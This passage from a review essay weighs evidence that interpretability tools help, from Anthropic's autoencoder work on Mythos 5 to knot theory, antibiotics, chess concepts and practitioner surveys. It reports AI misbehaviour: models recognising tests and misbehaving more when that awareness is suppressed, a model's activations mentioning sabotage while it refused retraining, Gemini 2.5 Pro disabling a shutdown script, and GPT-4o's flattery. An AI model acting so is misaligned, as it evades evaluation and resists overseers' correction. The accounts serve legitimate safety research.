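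The evidence for Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Anthropic compared the autoencoder with probes and with asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three methods distinguished simulated conversations from real ones, but they agreed only weakly about which conversations made the model most suspicious. The methods may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be inaccurate. Suppressing one of three patterns clearly increased misbehaviour, but some unrelated patterns had effects of similar size, so part of the increase may come simply from disturbing the model.

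### Could someone have guessed the causes?

The most serious challenge to these cases is that the tool may not have been necessary. *Would this change your answer?* took four published cases from the autoencoder paper: the foreign-language replies, the ignored tool result, the repeated wrong answer, and a case in which Opus 4.6 chose a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it. The researchers described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best explanations, ten times each. Both models' training data ended before the paper appeared, so they could not have read the answers. These are the numbers of attempts, out of ten, that included the published cause:

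| Case | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in another language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignored tool result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rhyme chosen in advance | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

A developer with access to the training data could have asked a model for three possible causes of the Russian replies and searched the data for evidence of each. That would probably have taken fewer resources than training an autoencoder. The people who wrote the test's descriptions knew the causes and may have unintentionally included helpful details, which would make the scores somewhat too high. Even so, these cases are poor evidence that the tool suggests causes nobody would otherwise think of.

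The reply is that a list of five possible causes doesn't show which one is right, and checking each of them can take a lot of work. In the Russian case, the autoencoder's texts gave the researchers a reason to take one explanation seriously, because the model represented the language before any obvious cue.

However, Karvonen and colleagues use the same distinction to argue for testing how well tools help people choose among possible causes. They expect that a leading model could nearly always name roughly the right cause of an odd behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses, which would make choosing the more important skill. In their test on natural behaviours, tools that read activations did not improve an agent's choices. They accept that the tools may still be useful for scanning many transcripts and flagging unusual ones, as Anthropic did during training. Auditors already look for suspicion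 of tests and graders, so in that case the tool supports an existing hypothesis.

### False statements in the autoencoder's texts

Most of the autoencoder's false statements about a conversation still relate to the conversation's subject. For example, its description of a passage on Korean history referred to a set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely mainly on general themes and repeated claims, which are more reliable than single details, and look for confirmation from another method.

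They also tried using the reconstructor, which turns the text back into activations, as a lie detector. Deleting a true statement from a text usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The difference was clear on average but varied too much to show whether a single statement was true.

All these rules come from statements about the input, which anyone can check against the original conversation. The rules may not work as well for statements about the model's motives, which can't be checked that way. The training method is another reason for caution, because the autoencoder first learned to imitate example descriptions from a Claude model that had to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" as it read a passage. The researchers say this introduces unknown biases, and it may make the texts sound more like a record of thoughts than they are.

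Some of the cases in the Mythos 5 card depend heavily on such statements. In one, the model had to search a collection of papers exhaustively but stopped after a single attempt. The tool's texts referred to running out of tokens, the units of text used to measure a model's budget, although the model had 2.43 million left. In another, the model calmly refused to consent to retraining and said it would not resist, while the texts mentioned sabotage. Anthropic warns that the conversation was about the model's autonomy, so the tool could have produced such ideas even if the model had not adopted them. An agent selected these transcripts by looking for conflicts between the model's words and its activations, so the examples are also more likely to include striking mistakes by the tool.

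Anthropic says it does not treat the texts as reliable readings of the model's thoughts. On their own, they indicate that the model associates its situation with a concept, but not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. The earlier card for Mythos Preview similarly treated repeated mentions of a concept as solid evidence only that the activations represent it.

### Influence on release decisions

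Anthropic mostly gives reasons other than interpretability findings for its most important recent decisions about releases and risk ratings. It limited Mythos Preview to a small group of partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour by Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the rest of the system card. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated this risk as low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

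Interpretability has had more influence on how far Anthropic trusts its own tests. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic remains fairly confident that its tests would reveal major problems, even though the model often recognises the tests. One reason is that the model's behaviour generally changed little when researchers suppressed the activation patterns associated with being tested. Anthropic also cites, among other reasons, its use of realistic internal data and the behaviour of earlier models after release. The suppression result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because behaviour would also change little if the researchers had failed to remove most of the model's suspicion.

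## Case reports: scientific knowledge drawn from models

Some models predict things that people can't, such as the best move in a difficult chess position. Inspecting such a model might teach people something about chess as well as about the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim include scientific knowledge among the goals that nobody can fully specify. A discovery counts as evidence for interpretability only if inspecting the model contributed something that its predictions alone did not, and if evidence from outside the model confirms the result.

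Many AI discoveries fail the first condition. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it, but they learned about it by watching the game. The second condition is needed because even a faithful explanation may describe an accidental pattern in the data, such as the hospital markers in chest X-rays.

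### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a proof can confirm what researchers learn from a model. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues studied knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe a knot by its invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is bent or stretched. Some invariants are geometric, such as hyperbolic volume, and others are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. The team suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds.

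They trained a neural network to predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants. It was right for 78 per cent of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25 per cent. This suggested that a link existed but not what it was. The researchers then calculated how sensitive the network's error L was to each input xᵢ, averaged over all the knots:

importance of input i = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Three numbers stood out: the longitudinal translation λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ. All three describe the geometry close to the knot. A new network that used only these three numbers was just as accurate. The mathematicians combined them into a quantity they called the natural slope:

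slope = real part of λ/μ

The signature was roughly half the slope, and a linear model that used only the slope was also right 78 per cent of the time.

The team's first conjecture was that twice the signature never differs from the slope by more than a fixed multiple of the volume plus a constant. Several large datasets supported this, but the researchers then constructed knots that broke the rule. They proved a revised version that includes another geometric invariant, the injectivity radius:

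|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

Here c is a constant. The theorem clearly meets the second condition, and the failed conjecture shows why agreement with data would not have been enough.

It is less clear whether this case meets the first condition. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, argues that conventional statistics would probably have found the same link, because there were only about 12 inputs and a simple formula connects the three relevant ones to the signature. Davis doesn't report trying this. *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture* (2024) says that the theorem surprised some topologists because it connects quantities that had seemed very different in character. A simpler method might have revealed the link, but apparently nobody had found it before.

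The details of the attribution also depend on the network. *KAN* (2024) repeated the analysis with a different type of network and found that the signature depended mostly on the real part of μ, whereas Davies and colleagues had found it depended mostly on the imaginary part. Both parts affect the slope, so either result would have led mathematicians to μ, but they can learn little from the exact ranking.

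Inspection contributed more to the team's second result, which is about Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, a tool in the mathematics of symmetry. According to a 40-year-old conjecture, each polynomial can be calculated from a particular graph. The largest graphs have more than 360,000 nodes, too many for a person to see a pattern. The researchers trained a network to predict the polynomials from the graphs, then used attribution to find the nodes in each graph that were most important to its predictions. One type of edge was unexpectedly common among these nodes, although the network had no information about edge types.

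This led the mathematicians to split each graph into two parts and prove a formula for calculating the polynomial from the parts. The proof covers only one of the several ways to split each graph. Davis accepts that simpler statistics would not have worked here and that the mathematicians learned something unexpected from the attribution. But they needed deep knowledge of the problem at almost every stage, including the design of the network.

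### A class of antibiotics

In chemistry, laboratory experiments can confirm knowledge drawn from a model. For *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 39,312 compounds for activity against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and for toxicity to human cells. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. The networks then predicted the activity and toxicity of about 12 million other compounds.

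For the most promising compounds, the researchers searched for a rationale, a part of the molecule that alone was enough for the networks to predict antibiotic activity. Compounds with the same rationale formed a candidate class. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in classes suggested by the rationales. One class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria and reduced infections in mice.

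These compounds worked in laboratory and mouse experiments, but those experiments do not show whether they are safe or effective in people. How much the rationales contributed is harder to measure, because chemists could have found active compounds by testing those with the best predictions. The rationales also identified a structure that the compounds share, so chemists know what to keep when they design related drugs. A direct test of the rationales' contribution would compare this search with one by a team that had only the predictions.

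### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for new ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any person. They represented each concept as a vector v, a list of weights on the network's activations. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along its preferred continuation, z⁺, with those along a weaker one, z⁻. They then found the vector with the smallest total weight that never scored the weaker continuation higher:

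minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

In practice, they compared the preferred continuation with several weaker ones. For concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoided, they reversed the inequality. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used only positions where two versions of different strength disagreed about the best move.

Most of the resulting vectors were of no use for teaching. For each one, the researchers collected positions that illustrated the concept and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in them. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then rejected a concept as insufficiently new unless its vector was easier to reconstruct from the activations that AlphaZero's own games produced than from those that human games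 produced. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that were left, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original set.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human experiment. Each received puzzles on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They attempted one set, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted a new set on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

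| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 25 to 47 per cent. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, then retreated to the same square. The weakness later allowed a queen sacrifice for a long-term advantage. Provoking a weakness is familiar in chess, but Schut and colleagues think combining it with this kind of sacrifice may be new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's calculations, and two of four afterwards.

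The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

A larger problem is that the study had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's general style, or started to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but consider it less likely with players who routinely search for moves that aren't obvious. They did include a control when they trained earlier versions of AlphaZero, and random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less than positions that illustrated a concept. The equivalent control here would be a second group of grandmasters who studied random positions.

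Without that group, the study doesn't show whether inspecting AlphaZero taught the grandmasters more than watching it play would have. The grandmasters saw only moves, never the vectors or any description of the concepts, so the inspection affected only which puzzles they received. The study also counted AlphaZero's choices as the right answers. That is reasonable for such a strong player, but a different chess program could have provided an independent check.

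### Features in protein and genome models

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to protein and genome models, which learn from biological sequences much as language models learn from text. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes earlier work that found thousands of features in one protein model that match binding sites and other known parts of proteins. These matches suggest that the autoencoder has found real biology, but biologists already knew about it. Any new biology would be among the features that match nothing known, and some of those may be noise.

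The number of features that seem meaningful depends on the standard used. For the autoencoder in the enzyme paper, AI agents wrote detailed biological descriptions of all 16,384 features. *RumiFold* (2026) applied a stricter test to another protein model, comparing its features with more than 9,000 known annotations on 100,000 proteins. Only 13.7 per cent of the features matched well enough to receive a label, and most of those detected a known protein family or domain. For an untrained autoencoder, the figure was 1.1 per cent. The two papers' figures aren't directly comparable because the models differ, but a language model can write a plausible description even of a feature with no clear meaning.

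Proteins with the same function tend to share short sequence patterns called motifs. Finding motifs by experiment is slow, and the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database listed only about 350 in 2025. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* presents a way to search for them in a protein model without labelled examples. To confirm a new motif, biologists would still need to show that changing the sequence changes what the protein does.

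Outside tests have also exposed the limits of features that seemed to have a clear meaning. Evo 2's developers reported that a sparse feature in their genome model detects prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA* tested the feature on other genomes. In some it was active only in the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. As in the tests of harmful requests, the feature was less accurate than a classifier trained for the task, in this case on Evo 2's internal representations. The feature scored 0.636 on average and the classifier scored 0.680, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

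### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a post by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reports a more specific hypothesis. Goodfire examined Pleiades, a model trained on DNA and on methylation, a chemical modification of DNA that affects how genes work. Another company, Prima Mente, had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, so the researchers expected the model to rely mainly on methylation.

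They used a sparse autoencoder and attribution to identify nine features responsible for most of the model's ability to detect the disease. All nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers then built a simple model from measurements of fragment length, using data from 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's. They tested it on 25 people from another study:

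| Measurements used | AUROC | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type that the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This partly meets the first condition, because the original model's diagnoses would not have led anyone to measure fragment length. But cancer researchers already use fragment length for early detection, so someone might have tried it for Alzheimer's without inspecting a model.

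The confirmation is much weaker. A simple model that works on new patients is better evidence than an attribution score, but with only 25 people the intervals are wide and overlap heavily, so they don't establish that fragment length is a better predictor than methylation. Even if it is, Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect a confounder or an artefact of data collection rather than the disease. The company said that validation in larger groups was under way, and the post reports no laboratory experiment on the biological mechanism.

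### Knowledge about models

Inspecting a model can also produce knowledge about the model itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes to show that AlphaZero's activations contain many human chess concepts, although it was not trained on human games. Chess players already knew these concepts, so the finding is about how AlphaZero represents chess.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the grandmaster study, the researchers also altered AlphaZero's activations to test whether it uses some of these concepts. For each set of 100 puzzles on one strategic theme, they strengthened the vector for that theme before the network chose a move. This could increase the number of puzzles it solved, especially when the vector had identified the theme accurately in earlier tests.

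Researchers have explained a much smaller network in far more detail. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They found that the network converts each number into angles and adds the angles using standard trigonometry:

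cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to be added, and w is a multiple of 2π/113, so that 113 steps bring the angle back to where it started. The network combines a few values of w to score each possible answer c:

score of c ∝ Σ cos(w(a + b − c))

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. For other answers, at least some of the cosines are smaller, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

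The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing a value of w that the network used made its answers much worse, while removing the others did no harm. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label on a feature, but it comes from a tiny network doing a task that people already understood completely. The account also doesn't cover every network that learns the task, since *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks with a somewhat different design can learn another algorithm for it.

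## Surveys, interviews and publication records

Case reports describe what a few specialists did with particular models. Researchers have also interviewed developers, surveyed scientists and counted publications to learn what people do with explanations in ordinary work. These studies can show that people use a method and think it helps, but not whether it does, because they don't compare people's results with and without the method.

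### Who uses explanations at work

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most of them struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs and hoped explanations would help. The other interviewees described how their organisations used explanations. They came from about 20 organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice in AI.

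The main users were the organisations' own engineers, who checked models before release. Feature attribution was by far the most common method. Of the eight deployments the paper lists, five served engineers and three served experts such as loan officers and content moderators. None served the people affected by the decisions, such as loan applicants.

Interviewees gave several reasons for this. Some explanations take too long to compute while a user waits, and some could expose private data. Explanations also often contradicted experts' judgement. Organisations generally assumed the experts were right, so some had an expert review explanations before users saw them. This review is a sensible precaution against unreliable methods, but it could filter out a faithful explanation that reveals a shortcut the model is using. Engineers found the same contradictions useful as signs of possible faults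 in the model.

Engineers don't always find the methods they use valuable. One research scientist said that "explainability was strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and at some organisations it became a formality.

More recent studies disagree about how common these tools are, partly because they cover different industries. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review, reports that practitioners have used interpretability toolkits more since 2023 and increasingly adapt SHAP and LIME to their audiences. But *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel. None of the 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff interviewed said outright that their organisation used explanation algorithms to understand its article recommendations,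 though one guessed that the engineers "probably use everything".

These teams mostly debugged by hand, for example by choosing a few users and checking what the model did for them. Three organisations had dashboards that helped engineers discuss the recommendations with editors. At one, editors objected when the system linked a report of arson attacks at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. They could see the problem without knowing how the model had produced the recommendation. Several interviewees also doubted that readers wanted explanations. One engineer recalled that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year.

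Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed ten practitioners and five academics who had experience explaining models that process text. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight interviewees had used SHAP and seven LIME. Most wanted explanations so they could justify a model's outputs and win users' trust, and fewer mentioned debugging. Eleven of the 15 said the methods did not meet their needs. They had no agreed way to tell whether an explanation was good, and the usual methods needed too much computation for large language models.

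The researchers contacted 94 experts to find these 15, so the study can't show how common explanation methods are. The participants' low satisfaction is still notable because they had chosen to work on explanations.

Ratings of new tools can be much more favourable. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025) reports that 89 per cent of practitioners agreed that a tool for explaining code-writing models could help with fine-tuning, and 56 per cent agreed that it could help with debugging. Both figures reflect only opinions about what the tool might do.

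The interviews also provide little evidence about how useful newer methods are to developers, because they were about SHAP and LIME, which are not the tools that researchers now study most. Of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed, 31 per cent were about concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, 18 per cent were about feature attribution, and 19 per cent were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability across three venues in 2025 and a 3.7-fold increase.

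### When explanations disagree

Developers who use several attribution methods on the same prediction often get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in the United States who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. For example, one data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

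The data scientists mainly compared the five to ten features with the highest scores. Krishna and colleagues turned this into a measure for any two explanations:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

If two methods each list five features and share three, their feature agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Rank agreement is stricter and counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

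The team compared six attribution methods on tabular data, news texts and photographs. For a neural network that predicted a risk score from seven facts about each defendant, feature agreement was fairly high, but the test compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and lists chosen at random would score 0.71 on average. The order of the features is more informative here. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other.

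On news texts, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, agreement depended on the unit of comparison. LIME and a version of SHAP, which scored large regions of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a model's output is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10. The gradient method scores a at 3 and b at 1, because increasing a raises the output more than increasing b by the same amount. Another method multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which gives 3 for a and 10 for b, because b contributes more to this output. A developer who asks only which feature is more important would get opposite answers from the two methods.

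To see how people choose between explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 academics and industry practitioners five pairs each. The most common reasons for preferring one were that its method had better theory or was more recent (33 per cent) and that the explanation matched the participant's intuition (32 per cent). Choosing by intuition is risky when looking for a fault. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment, the explanations that matched law students' expectations concealed the model's use of race.

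The paper's summary gives a figure of 86 per cent for responses in which practitioners used arbitrary rules or didn't know how to resolve disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 participants who said they had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. The other two suggested measuring the explanations' quality, for example their faithfulness. The sample is small. The confusion is understandable, since different measures of faithfulness can also favour different methods.

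### Citations and tests with people

Interpretability has a clearer influence on other research. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) covers 185,384 papers, made up of every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language processing, plus the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. In 2023, a random interpretability paper at these conferences had a 57.1 per cent chance of being cited more than a random paper on machine translation. Most citations to interpretability papers came from work on other subjects.

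A citation may only acknowledge earlier work, so the team looked more closely at the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability. According to a citation database's labels, interpretability work had strongly influenced 22 of them. More than a third of the less prominent papers that it had strongly influenced proposed new methods. Orgad and colleagues read the study as evidence that the influence is mostly conceptual. The figures also support the more favourable reading that interpretability has contributed to many new methods but has not driven most of the best-known ones.

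However, Mosbach and colleagues' definition of interpretability research covers any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how models behave. This includes influential datasets for measuring stereotypes, which test a model's outputs without explaining them. Some of the influence they report therefore comes from behavioural testing.

They also surveyed 138 people, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability. Of the respondents, 133 considered interpretability important. Most thought that progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. Interpretability researchers may know the field's weaknesses better, or they may read more of its average papers while outsiders see only the best. The survey provides little evidence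 about industry, since 41 per cent of respondents were doctoral students and only one was an industry practitioner who didn't do research.

A paper can be influential without showing that its explanations help anyone. Suh and colleagues searched Scopus, a large publication database, for titles and abstracts with "XAI" or with words such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". After excluding reviews and papers not in English, they had 18,254 papers. They then kept only papers in which a word such as "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview".

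This second search found 253 papers. The researchers read them, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested their explanations on people and 109 had not:

128 / 18,254 = 0.7 per cent

The true share is almost certainly higher. The second search did not use "study" or "participants" as search terms, so it would miss an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 40 participants". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to just 7 per cent. But the share was 11 per cent in Moshkovitz and colleagues' review, and about one in five in an earlier review of 300 papers that Suh and colleagues cite. The three reviews cover different papers, but in each of them most papers did not test explanations on people. Some of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were poorly reported, and 13 of the 128 papers didn't give the number of participants.

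### Practical aims and full understanding

Researchers disagree about how to respond to this record. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) replies to several kinds of sceptic, including those who think the best models will always be too complex to understand. Potts answers that neural networks are deterministic systems that people designed, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on.

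Potts responds to the criticism that interpretability has not improved models with two examples. In 2013, researchers used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that outperformed all others at the time. Studies of how language models represent word order also led to designs that can handle much longer texts. Potts counts informal analysis as interpretability, so these examples are better evidence for the value of studying models closely than for the value of specialised tools.

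Potts accepts one criticism, that interpretability has done little for safety so far. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to examine the model's activations. Potts would rely on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

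In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to explain why a Google DeepMind team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, but largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted an activation pattern associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

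The DeepMind team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which have a clear result and stand in for a larger safety goal. Its best argument for this approach is that it spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, but could not say what a better score meant for safety. It learned far more by testing whether the autoencoders helped with particular tasks.

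The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to look inside the model.

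Proxy tasks have their own risks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a test and still miss real deception. A commenter on the post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects too many to do so because they enjoy it.

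Researchers who still aim for full understanding have a strong argument that behavioural tests can't settle whether a model has certain faults. An honest model and one waiting for a chance to deceive might give the same answers on every available test. These researchers compare behavioural experiments to finding a software fault by printing one value at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

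The main objection is that no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. If researchers settle for a well-supported answer, their goal is much closer to DeepMind's. Researchers have understood the tiny network that adds numbers modulo 113 in detail, but that doesn't show the same will be possible for a large language model.

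Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability findings by whether they are actionable, meaning that they lead people to do something outside interpretability research that they would not have done otherwise. Their best argument is that using a finding also tests it, because a repair based on a false account of the model is less likely to work. They don't expect every paper to have an immediate use. For example, a 2021 paper described part of a language model as a memory that matches patterns to stored information, and other researchers later used this idea to edit facts in models.

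The standard seems hard to meet, even for people who support it. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable. The idea has nevertheless spread. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, evaluates methods by both their practical effects and the understanding they provide.

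Much of the remaining disagreement is about the future of AI. The DeepMind team thinks the first truly dangerous systems may arrive fairly soon and will probably resemble today's language models, which favours methods that already work on those models. Defenders of full understanding expect later systems to look very different, and think their approach could take ten years to produce useful results.
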